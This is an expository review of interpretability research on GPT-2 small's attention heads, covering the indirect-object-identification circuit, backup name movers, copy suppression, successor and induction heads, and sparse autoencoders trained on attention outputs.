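The output of the S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers in two ways. It could identify the name to avoid ("John"), which Wang and colleagues called the token signal, or the place to avoid, which they called the position signal. They separated the two by replacing the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Random new names in the same pattern keep the position signal and make the token signal irrelevant. Exchanging "Mary" and the first "John" keeps the token signal and reverses the position signal. The resulting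 logit differences were:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative value means the model gave "John" the higher probability. With both signals reversed, it favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one. Wang and colleagues found that 2.31*p* + 0.99*t* fits the six values well, where *p* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for the three token signals. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main part of the signal as an instruction to avoid either the first or the second name in the opening clause.

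This left open how the model represents which name came first. Adding text to the start of the sentence hardly changed the result (3.57, against 3.56 before), so the absolute position of the names is not important. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found features suggesting that the signal depends instead on whether the repeated name's first occurrence was before or after the word "and".

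They tested this idea without the autoencoders, by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from altered prompts. One set of prompts used new names and added text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Only the order of the names around "and" stayed the same, and the model kept 93% of its logit difference. The other set only replaced "and" with "alongside", and the model kept about 43%. On this scale, 0% is the result of setting the layers' outputs at S2 to zero.

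The first result rules out distance as the main signal, since the extra text changed the distance. The second confirms that the word "and" is important. L5H5 and L6H9 attend to the token after the first "John", which is "and" if John is named first and "went" if he is named second, so they could detect the order from that token. The remaining 43% is harder to interpret. "Alongside" also joins two names and may carry part of the same signal, or the model may have another way to tell the order. The experiment replaced the outputs of whole layers, so it does not show how much of the signal each head carries.

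The order of the names also affects what the name movers receive. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt by finding the signals that caused each head to attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to which name came first, and the wording of the sentence made little difference. L9H9 appeared in both groups but received very different signals. When the indirect object came second, four heads marked it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". L8H6 wrote the same signal at END, so L9H9's query matched the key at the indirect object. When the indirect object came first, L9H9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

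Wang and colleagues had left the name movers' keys out of their analysis, reasoning that the indirect object comes too early in the sentence to carry much information about the task. Franco and colleagues' result suggests that the keys do matter in at least one of the two orders. But the team treats the descriptions of the signals as only suggestive, because a language model both wrote and graded them.

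### Backup name movers

Although the three name movers have the largest positive direct effects on the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three at once. They repeated the path patching with those heads ablated and found that other heads were now supplying the name. They selected the eight with effects above 2% that did not already belong to another class, and called them backup name movers.

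The eight backup name movers behave differently from one another. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 behave much like the regular name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. L11H2 attends more to the first "John", and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the 2% cutoff was arbitrary and that they had not studied these differences closely. The negative name movers also contributed to the recovery, since they lowered the right answer's logit less than before, and L10H7 began to raise it.

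This makes it harder to say what any head's role is. Ablating L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 barely affects performance on the task, even though they have the largest positive direct effects in the intact model. Both measurements are correct, because the three heads normally supply much of the answer but the model can do almost as well without them. Removing only a backup head from an intact model may also change very little, although that head matters when the heads it backs up are removed. A claim about a head's role therefore has to specify which other heads are working.

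Wang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so makes it more likely to develop backups for them. Researchers now call such compensation self-repair.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues set three tests for their circuit. The first, faithfulness, measures whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. They mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit, and each head in it at the positions where that head had no assigned role. Only 1.1% of the combinations of head and position remained, but the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the original 3.56.

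The 26 heads achieved this with all twelve MLPs still running. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, and removing the other eleven together brings it to −1.1. Faithfulness is also a poor guide to which heads belong in the circuit, because a simpler 13-head version without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference.

The second test, completeness, is meant to detect missing parts. If a model has two parallel mechanisms, either of which can do the task, a circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. But if researchers removed that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would have nothing left, while the model could still do the task. A complete circuit should match the model no matter how many of the circuit's heads researchers remove from both.

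The IOI circuit matched the model well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but it clearly failed the strictest form of this test. For that form, they searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time, and found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. One of these sets consisted of L2H2, L5H5, L5H8, L9H6 and L9H9. Such sets mix several classes, so it is hard to tell from them what the circuit is missing.

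The third test, minimality, checks whether each head matters once some of the others are gone. All 26 heads passed, though some only barely. With the other three S-inhibition heads already removed from the circuit, removing L8H10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, a change equal to 22% of the full model's value. The equivalent change for L9H0 and L11H9 was from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1% of the full model's value.

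Despite these gaps, researchers often treat the circuit as the correct answer when they test methods for finding circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks six automatic methods by comparing the heads they rank highest with the classes of Wang and colleagues. This assumes that there is only one right circuit, which Chen, Jin and colleagues dispute in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). They used an optimizer to search for a small set of connections between components that could do the IOI task with all other connections set to zero. They then searched for a second set, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96, but each picked the right name every time.

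Chen and colleagues conclude that a task can have many valid mechanisms in the same model. They distinguish this from backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. However, their control suggests that the second set does not act as a spare copy in the intact model. When they kept every connection except those in the first set, including 1,193 of the second set's 1,289, accuracy was 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. The second set therefore works when almost everything else is switched off, but not when most of the model is running.

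The result is still a good reason to distrust any circuit when the main evidence for it is that it works in isolation. The evidence for the roles of the individual IOI heads is better, because path patching starts from the model's computation on the prompt and changes one path.

### When the prompt changes

If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues had predicted this weakness from the circuit, although they conceded that someone could have found it without the circuit.

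Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined what the heads do on such prompts. They inserted one or two sentences about Mary before the final clause and compared the whole model with the original circuit. They then used path patching to find a new circuit for each format. The table gives the logit differences.

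| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the full model on the new prompts. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. In a standard prompt, only the second "John" is a repeat, so the original circuit includes the paths from that position to the duplicate-token heads, and the test ablates the paths from all other positions. On the new prompts, this ablation removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated, so the circuit still suppresses "John" and gets the right answer for the wrong reason. L8H6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mostly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

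The new circuits used the same 26 heads as the original. They added connections from the repeated occurrences of "Mary", which increased the number of connections from 110 to 120 and 130. The heads kept their roles in the new formats, with some adjustments. The S-inhibition heads can suppress either repeated name, so Nainani and colleagues call them inhibition heads. L5H8 favors "Mary", but L7H3 and L7H9 still attend mainly to the second "John", which may be why the model usually gets the answer right.

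L2H2's behavior differed the most from its label, "previous-token head". Such a head should attend equally to either name from the token after it, but L2H2 gave an average weight of about 0.57 to the name that came first and 0.26 to the other. The model also did better when "Mary" came first, with a logit difference of 2.83 against 1.20. Nainani and colleagues proposed that L2H2 helps decide which name to suppress, but the evidence is a correlation between its attention and the model's performance.

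The new circuits reproduce only about 77% of the model's logit difference, so other components may well contribute on these prompts. Circuits with the same heads can also connect them differently. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found the most important connections separately for each of 1,000 sentences from a task. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no connections in common. Circuits for IOI and greater-than also depended on the template. This is compatible with Nainani and colleagues' result if the model reuses the same heads but connects them differently, much as L9H9 keeps its role but receives different signals when the order of the names changes.

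### Acronyms and years

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied three-letter acronyms of invented phrases, such as "WVZ" for "Wreck Vibe Zipper". They replaced head outputs with outputs from prompts that had different words or letters, and found a circuit of eight heads. Four "letter movers" (L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4) attend to the capital letter of the word whose initial comes next and copy it. L1H0, L2H2 and L4H11 pass information from one word to the next, and L5H8 helps move it to the position where the model predicts the next letter. Mean-ablating all the other heads left performance the same or slightly better. The copying is clear in the combined OV circuits of the four letter movers but faint in L8H11 alone, although L8H11 had the largest effect on the third letter.

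Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Seven heads (L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8, L8H11 and L9H1) carry the starting year to the end of the prompt, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 use it to favor later years. They measured the total probability of later years minus that of all others. This was 81.7% for the whole model and 72.7% when only the circuit received the real starting year and the rest of the model received "01". It fell to −36.6% when the circuit received "01" and the rest received the real year. The heads that they examined mainly raised the logit of the starting year itself and did not compare numbers.

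### The same heads on other text

Studies of the three tasks assign roles to 33 of the 144 heads, including eight that have roles in two tasks. The names of these roles depend on the task, so L9H9 is called a name mover in one study and a letter mover in another. Both labels could describe a single mechanism that copies whatever the head attends to, or the head could contain two separate mechanisms. Neither study was designed to distinguish these possibilities.

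Four of the seven greater-than heads, L5H1, L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10, are among the five strongest induction heads on random text. The prompt about the war contains "17" followed by "32" and ends with another "17", so an induction head should attend to "32" and copy it. Hanna and colleagues observed something close to this. These heads probably do nothing specific to years or to comparing numbers, so studying them only on this task would give a misleading idea of their function. In the IOI task, L5H5 and L6H9 use a similar attention pattern to help locate a repeated name.

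Hanna and colleagues also found that the greater-than circuit responds to prompts where it gives the wrong answer. If a prompt states that a war ended in 1732 and leaves the model to fill in the year it started, the model still predicts a year after 1732, using the same circuit. The name "greater-than" describes what the circuit achieves on the original prompts, but a broader range of prompts triggers it.

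Studying a head on one task may also miss most of what it does. L10H2 is a minor backup name mover in the IOI circuit. Kissane and colleagues ablated each head in layer 10 on two unrelated tasks, copying a digit from earlier in the text and completing the random-looking string at the end of a web address. L10H2 had the largest effect of any head in the layer on both, which could not have been predicted from its IOI role. Wang and colleagues also saw signs that name movers act outside IOI. When they ran the model on repeated random tokens, most of the regular and backup name movers raised the logit of the correct next token.

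If a head has a large effect on a task, as L8H10 does on IOI, that task could be most of what the head does or a small part of it. The 111 heads without a role in these three tasks may be important for other tasks.

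## Single heads studied across ordinary text

To learn what a head does in general, researchers have to test an explanation on ordinary text rather than prompts written for one task. In GPT-2 small, they have done this thoroughly for one head, L10H7. They have also tested L9H1, L5H1 and L5H5 beyond a single task, though less completely.

### Copy suppression in L10H7

L10H7 is a negative name mover in the IOI task, where it lowers the logit of the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found that it does much the same on ordinary text, and that this lowers the model's loss on average.

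The text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", but components in earlier layers predict a second "love", because a word that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear again. This prediction is present in the residual stream at "and" as a vector along the unembedding direction for "love". L10H7 computes its query from the stream, so the query matches the key at the earlier "love" and the head attends there. Its OV circuit then writes a vector that points against that unembedding direction, which lowers the logit for "love" and makes "war" more probable.

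The weights support both halves of this account. McDougall and colleagues built a query from each token's unembedding vector and compared it with keys for the whole vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. They also passed each token through the OV circuit, and in 84.70% of cases the token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. The exceptions were often function words such as "of" and "the", which are seldom useful to copy.

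Copy suppression also explains why L10H7 has a fairly high induction score. On repeated text, induction heads predict the token that came next the first time, and L10H7 then attends to that token and lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues reported in a 2023 preprint that L10H7 had the highest score of any head in GPT-2 small for suppressing both the indirect object in IOI and the repeated token in random sequences, two behaviors that had looked task-specific but that copy suppression explains.

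### What the 76.9% measures

To find out how much of L10H7 this account covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. The head's output at any position is a sum of vectors, one from each token it attends to. They restricted this sum in two ways:

- They kept the vectors only from the 5% of tokens in the context that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the others with their averages.
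- From each remaining vector, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.

They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the intact model's, using the KL divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is a token's probability in the intact model and *q* its probability after the change. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. The share of the head's direct effect that the account explains is 1 − *D*₁/*D*₂, where *D*₁ is the average divergence with the restricted head and *D*₂ is the average with the head's direct effect mean-ablated. On OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, this share was 76.9%.

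Restricting only what the head writes left 81.1% of the effect, and restricting only where it reads left 95.2%. Part of the loss probably occurs because L10H7 often suppresses a variant of the attended token more than the token itself, such as "prison" when it attends to "prisons", and the test keeps only the part directed at the exact token.

The figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which is most of its total effect. Ablating the direct path raised the loss by 0.0102, compared with 0.0016 for all the indirect paths through later components. More seriously, the test keeps the head's real attention weights on the tokens that pass the filter, so it doesn't measure how well the account predicts those weights. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention from the predicted tokens alone, they recovered only 25% of the effect. They reached 61% by including related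 words and fitting two numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

The result also depends on the measure. The account explains 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases cannot cancel out. They can cancel because L10H7 worsens the prediction almost as often as it improves it. The same test also recovered more than half the effect of many other heads in layers 9 to 11, most of which are not known for copy suppression. L10H7 had the highest score, but its 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored close to zero.

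### How far L11H10 does the same

McDougall and colleagues also classify L11H10, the other negative name mover, as a copy suppression head, but most of their evidence for it comes from IOI. They calculated from the weights how a name mover's output affects the attention of later heads. For both L10H7 and L11H10, copying a name typically attracted more attention to that name than to any of the other 140 names they tested. When they replaced the name movers' outputs with outputs from sentences with unrelated names, both heads barely attended more to "Mary" than to the first "John".

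The two heads also compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has suppressed a prediction, L11H10 has less left to suppress. If L11H10 doesn't receive L10H7's output, it suppresses the same token again, and this extra suppression accounts for up to half of L10H7's small indirect effect on the loss. In IOI, the two heads together account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are ablated, because they have less copying to suppress. L11H10 therefore seems to use the same mechanism, but it scored lower on the test where L10H7 scored 76.9%, and nobody has studied its behavior on ordinary text as closely.

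### From Monday to Tuesday

L9H1 raises the logit of the next item in a series. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues gave the model seven prompts of the form "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". They applied the unembedding to each head's output and looked for heads that gave the right day a higher logit than the other six. L9H1 was the only head that did so on all seven prompts. With months, it was right on 11 of 12, more than any other head.

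L9H1 put only 0.21 of its attention on the day in the prompt and most of the rest on the start-of-text marker. Forcing it to attend only to the day improved the model's answers. L10H3 put 0.71 of its attention on the day and copied it, and mean-ablating it hurt performance more than ablating any other head. The copying may help because L9H1 also raises irrelevant tokens, and L10H3 raises the names of days above them. Gould, Ho and colleagues tested a circuit with only these two heads and the MLPs in layers 0 and 9, with the heads' attention fixed on the day. It gave the right answer for all seven days.

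Removing L10H7 also raised the probability of the correct day. This is a little surprising, since L10H7 should suppress "Monday", which is in the prompt, and so make "Tuesday" more likely. Perhaps the unembedding vectors for days are so similar that suppressing one day suppresses them all, but the study did not test this.

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes how heads like L9H1 work in several families of models. The first MLP turns the embedding of "Monday" into a vector that later components use to identify the token. The head's OV circuit maps this vector to one that, when unembedded, gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day. The same path takes "2" to "3". The head must produce the next item itself, because the first MLP's output does not already contain it. When the researchers decoded GPT-2 small's residual stream just after the first MLP, they got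 the next item less than 1% of the time. They typically got a word that completes a common phrase, such as "time" after "first".

### Scoring succession

Gould, Ong and colleagues score a head from its weights, without running the model on text. They take tokens from eight series: numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals, days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months and letters. A token passes if the head gives its successor a higher logit than any other member of the same series. The score is the share of tokens that pass, and a head that scores above one half is a successor head. Successor heads are common, but GPT-2 Large has none by this standard.

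Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, scored the heads of GPT-2 small with a different test, in which the successor must be among the top five tokens in the whole vocabulary. L9H1 scored 87.37% on numerals from 1 to 97 and 90.63% on number words, while the average head scored about 3% on each. No other head scored higher on numerals.

L9H1 failed this test on months, however. Its top three tokens for "August" were "ighth", "eighth" and "ninth". This is compatible with its success on 11 of 12 months in the earlier study, because that study compared months only with one another, and L9H1 can rank "September" above the other months while ranking "ninth" higher still. It apparently represents August as the eighth item of a series and only weakly retains that the series is months.

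Attention patterns are a poor way to identify successor heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for these heads in three larger models by measuring attention to the most recent item in a series. The top candidate put at least 78% of its attention there in two of the models, but in Pythia 1B it put only 7% there and 91% on the token before.

### The components around L9H1

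Lan and colleagues also studied longer series embedded in text. One of their prompts gives the birth months of three people as February, March and April, and stops before a fourth person's month. They searched for a circuit for numerals, number words and months, then removed heads from it one at a time. Removing L9H1 reduced the logit difference between the next item and the last one given by 28% to 43%, depending on the series.

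Three other heads had similar effects. L1H5 attends from one member of a series to others of the same kind, which fits the succession label that a later survey of all the heads gave it. L4H4 does this mainly when the items are in order, and L7H11 appears to carry the information to the last position. Removing L4H4 reduced performance on months by 73%, more than removing L9H1 did. L1H5 had no reported effect on months. The descriptions of these three heads come mostly from attention patterns. The effects were measured by removing heads from the isolated circuit, so they may differ in the full model.

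It is less clear how much of the increment L9H1 itself supplies. Lan and colleagues found that the model's leading prediction usually changed from the last item to the next only after the MLP in layer 9, and concluded that this MLP is mainly responsible for the increment. Gould, Ho and colleagues saw a similar change with days but thought the MLP was lowering the logit of the day already mentioned. Both explanations fit the change in ranking, since either raising the logit of "Tuesday" or lowering that of "Monday" would put "Tuesday" first. Removing the MLP reduced performance by over 90% in Lan and colleagues' test, but performance there was the next item's logit minus the last item's, so this result also fits both explanations.

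### One role or several?

Incrementing numbers, months and weekdays counts as one role rather than three if the same directions in the OV circuit handle them all. Gould, Ong and colleagues looked for such directions in L12H0 of Pythia-1.4B, a larger model than GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the first MLP and found ten features that track the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February" and "second".

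They then subtracted the feature for 5 from the head's input for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, which made the head output "eighth", as it would for "seventh". Edits that increased the last digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, but did not work for days or letters. Numbers and months therefore share part of one mechanism in L12H0, while days probably use something else. Gould, Ong and colleagues found similar features in two more models, including a version of GPT-2 Medium, but this is only indirect evidence about L9H1.

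L12H0 also does things that have little to do with succession. Gould, Ong and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from its training data and categorized the cases where the head's direct effect lowered the loss. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction. The head also completed acronyms, copied earlier tokens and predicted items beyond the next one in a series. Cases that fitted none of these categories accounted for 28.7% of the reduction.

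L9H1 behaves similarly in at least some ways. Its top three tokens for "78" are "79", "80" and "81". This would help on the greater-than task, where L9H1 is one of the seven heads in the circuit. It also copies, with the numeral itself among its top five tokens 59% of the time. Nobody has measured how much of its effect on ordinary text comes from succession.

### Long and short matches in layer 5

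L5H1 and L5H5 both score about 0.93 on the standard induction test, but Kissane and colleagues noticed a difference when they examined the sparse autoencoder features most associated with each head. The features for L5H1 tended to be active only when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage.

Kissane and colleagues measured how the induction scores of L5H1 and L5H5 change with the length of the match in random text. If a text contains "red river bank" and later "red river", an induction head should attend to "bank", and the match is two tokens long. If the later text is "wide river", only one token matches. L5H1's score was below 0.3 with a one-token match and rose above 0.7 with longer ones, while L5H5 scored about 0.7 with just one token. The standard test doesn't show this difference because nearly every match in a long repeated block is itself long.

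They also found long matches in GPT-2's training text and broke them. In the example, this would mean replacing one "red" with a random token so that only "river" still matched. L5H1's average attention to the induction position fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's remained at 0.43. L5H1 therefore specializes in long prefixes on real text too, and L5H5 can work with short ones.

This would explain why L5H5 is in the IOI circuit and L5H1 is not. The second "John" in an IOI sentence usually follows a different token from the first, so the match is one token long. In the greater-than prompt, "the year 17" appears twice, a match of three tokens, and both heads are in the greater-than circuit.

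Kissane and colleagues did not explain how L5H1 detects a longer match. In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head adds information about one earlier token to the key. L5H1 must also receive information about the token before that, or about whether the two tokens occurred together, and the source of this information is unknown. Both experiments measure only where the two heads attend.

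### Comparing the accounts

| Head | Account | Text used | Share of behavior explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | copy suppression | ordinary web text | 76.9% of its direct effect on predictions |
| L9H1 | succession | short prompts about days, months and numbers, and single tokens | not measured on ordinary text |
| L5H1 | induction with long prefixes | random tokens, and selected examples from training text | not measured |
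| L5H5 | induction with short prefixes | the same as for L5H1 | not measured |

Only L10H7 has an account of its overall behavior. The evidence shows that the other three heads do what their labels describe, but not whether this is most of what they do or a small part.

The 38.2% for Pythia's successor head is not directly comparable with the 76.9%, because Gould, Ong and colleagues sorted examples by type instead of replacing the head's output with a simpler version. McDougall and colleagues also sorted examples, and 80% fitted copy suppression, but they sampled only from the 5% of completions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which probably favored its main role.

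### Why so few heads

L10H7 was unusually well suited to this kind of study. Its effect on the output is mostly direct, so McDougall and colleagues could describe it in terms of tokens and their logits. They found that all heads in layers 0 to 8 except L8H10 have small direct effects. A head like L4H11 matters because later heads use its output, so a general account of it would also have to explain how they use it.

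L10H7 also has one dominant role. If about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, as Kissane and colleagues estimate, a single explanation per head will leave out much of what most heads do. Researchers would need a separate hypothesis for each role and a way to tell which role is active on a given text.

The work is also slow for what it yields. Researchers designed the test for L10H7 around one hypothesis about that head, and a different hypothesis would need a different test. Yet removing L10H7's direct effect raises the model's average loss by only about a third of one percent. Researchers had a reason to study L10H7 because it made the right answer less likely in IOI, but most other heads have never stood out in that way.

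## Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require a hypothesis about what a head does, unlike the test of copy suppression in L10H7. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers and used the features to label all 144 heads. The labels are useful to the extent that the features describe the heads' outputs well.

### Twelve heads in one vector

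Kissane and colleagues took each head's weighted average of value vectors, which has 64 numbers, before the output matrix maps it to the residual stream. They joined the averages of all twelve heads in a layer end to end into one vector, z, with 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. Each head has its own block of 64 in z, so one can tell which part of a feature belongs to which head. The layer's final output also has 768 numbers, but it is a sum in which the heads' contributions overlap. Because the output matrix is linear, Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features before and after it.

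An SAE trained on a single head's output cannot represent a behavior that several heads produce together (attention head superposition). If L9H6 and L9H9 each wrote half of a signal that "James" comes next, separate SAEs would each find only one half, which might look like noise. An SAE trained on z, the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, can learn a single direction that spans both heads.

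The SAE rewrites z as

z = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b + ε

Each d is a feature's direction, a vector of length 1, and each f is that feature's activation on the current token. Activations are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero on any given token. The vector b is the same for every token, and ε is the error, the part of z that the SAE does not reproduce. To compute an activation, the SAE takes the dot product of z with another learned vector, w, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero.

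Training minimizes the average over a large body of text of

‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes feature activity, which trains the SAE to reconstruct each vector from a few features. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The SAEs have 24,576 features each in ten layers and 49,152 each in layers 5 and 7, for a total of 344,064. Kissane and colleagues trained each one overnight on a single graphics card, using web text in pieces of 128 tokens. The training data therefore missed anything a head does only over longer distances.

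### Assigning a feature to heads

Each direction d has 768 numbers, which divide into twelve slices of 64, one per head. The longer a head's slice, the more of the feature the SAE places in that head's output. The attribution score of feature i for head k is the length of the head's slice divided by the sum of all twelve lengths:

hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖ + … + ‖dᵢ₁₂‖)

Feature 29342 in layer 7 scores 0.49 for L7H9, about six times the 0.083 (1/12) that each head would score if all the slices were equally long. The score understates the head's dominance because it uses lengths rather than squared lengths. If the other eleven slices were equally long, L7H9's slice would account for 91% of the direction's squared length.

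Other features have more than one main contributor. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists a feature in layer 9 that scores 0.27 for L9H9, 0.22 for L9H6 and no more than 0.09 for any other head. The feature raises the logit of "Vaughan" the most, followed by "Vaughn", which fits these two heads' role as name movers in the IOI task. The site's automatically generated explanation does not mention names and instead describes the feature as brief statements about roles and their significance.

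### Tracing an activation to its source

The attribution score comes from the weights, so it is the same for every text. Direct feature attribution shows which heads activate a feature on a particular token. Apart from the constants, the activation is the dot product w·z, which splits into twelve dot products, one for each head's block. If the "Vaughan" feature has an activation of 5.0 on some token, L9H9 might supply 3.5 of this, L9H6 1.2 and the other ten heads 0.3.

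Each head's block is a weighted sum of value vectors, so researchers can also split the 3.5 by the position it came from. If 3.2 of that came from an earlier "Vaughan", then L9H9 is activating the feature by copying information from the name. Kissane and colleagues call this attribution by source position. They also applied the split repeatedly to trace features back through earlier attention layers, but could not continue through the MLPs, which are not linear.

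Ranking a head's features by how much of their variation the head supplies would probably be better than ranking them by the weight score, but it takes more computation. The two rankings usually agree, though less well for some heads, such as L8H5. Both methods take the attention pattern as given, so they can show that L9H9 brought information from "Vaughan", but not why it attended there.

### Results in each layer

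| Layer | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
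| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |

To estimate the share of interpretable features, two members of the team together examined 30 random features per layer. For each feature, they looked at the 20 passages where it was most active, random passages where it was less active, and the tokens whose logits it raised. They accepted a feature only if they saw a clear pattern throughout. On average across the layers, they accepted 80%. With so few features per layer, the confidence intervals are wide, and even those for layers 5 and 8 overlap. The early layers do seem easier to interpret than layer 8, but the smaller differences between layers could easily be chance.

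The percentages exclude dead features, those that did not activate once in 100,000 inputs. Dead features are a particular problem for SAEs trained on attention. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that attention outputs effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions in several model families, including GPT-2, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. An SAE starts from random directions, and many of those point mostly into the unused dimensions and never become active. Starting the directions within the used dimensions and changing the training algorithm cut dead features from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million features for Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model. The paper measured attention outputs after the output matrix, which adds to the collapse, so SAEs trained on z are probably affected somewhat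 less.

### What "loss recovered" hides

To calculate loss recovered, Kissane and colleagues ran the model three times, once as normal, once with a layer's z replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, and once with z set to zero. The score is

1 − (L_SAE − L_normal) / (L_zero − L_normal)

where each L is the model's average loss. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zero scores 0%.

The denominator has a large effect on the score. Suppose the normal loss is 3.00 and rises to 3.10 with the SAE, 3.20 if z is set to its mean and 3.50 if z is set to zero. The SAE then recovers 80% of the loss compared with zero ablation, but only 50% compared with mean ablation. Part of the 80% comes from the constant vector b, which contains no information about what the heads do on a particular text. Kissane and colleagues acknowledged that zero ablation may be too harsh, but said they used it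 to match earlier work. They recommended that researchers also report the raw losses.

Percentages for different layers are also hard to compare. If zeroing one layer raises the loss by 1.00 and zeroing another raises it by 0.10, SAEs that recover 80% in each layer still raise it by 0.20 and 0.02 respectively. Layer 0's 99% may therefore reflect a large increase in loss from zeroing that layer as well as a good SAE.

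### Families of features

Kissane and colleagues grouped features into families by purpose. They found induction, local context and high-level context features in every model they studied, and the other families in GPT-2 small. The examples marked "two-layer" in the table come from GELU-2L, a two-layer model they studied first.

| Family | Example of what a feature represents | Where | Main heads |
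|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | "-" comes next, because it followed this token earlier | layer 5 | L5H5 |
| Local context | the text is inside a question starting with "Which" | two-layer | several |
| High-level context | the text is about pets | two-layer | mostly one |
| Duplicate token | this token has occurred before | layer 3 | L3H0 |
| Succession | "16" came earlier, so "17" comes next | layer 9 | L9H1 |
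| Name mover | "James" comes next | layer 9 | L9H6, L9H9 |
| Suppression | "paper" has occurred, so it is less likely | layer 10 | L10H7 |
| Common phrase | "half" comes next after "two and a" | layer 9 | – |

Five of the families match roles that other researchers had found for the same heads by different methods, which is good evidence that the SAEs capture something real. But familiar roles are also easier to recognize, so this list probably overrepresents them. The "half" feature requires the model to combine two facts, that the current token is "a" and that a number and "and" came before it. This surprised Kissane and colleagues, who would have expected an MLP to do it.

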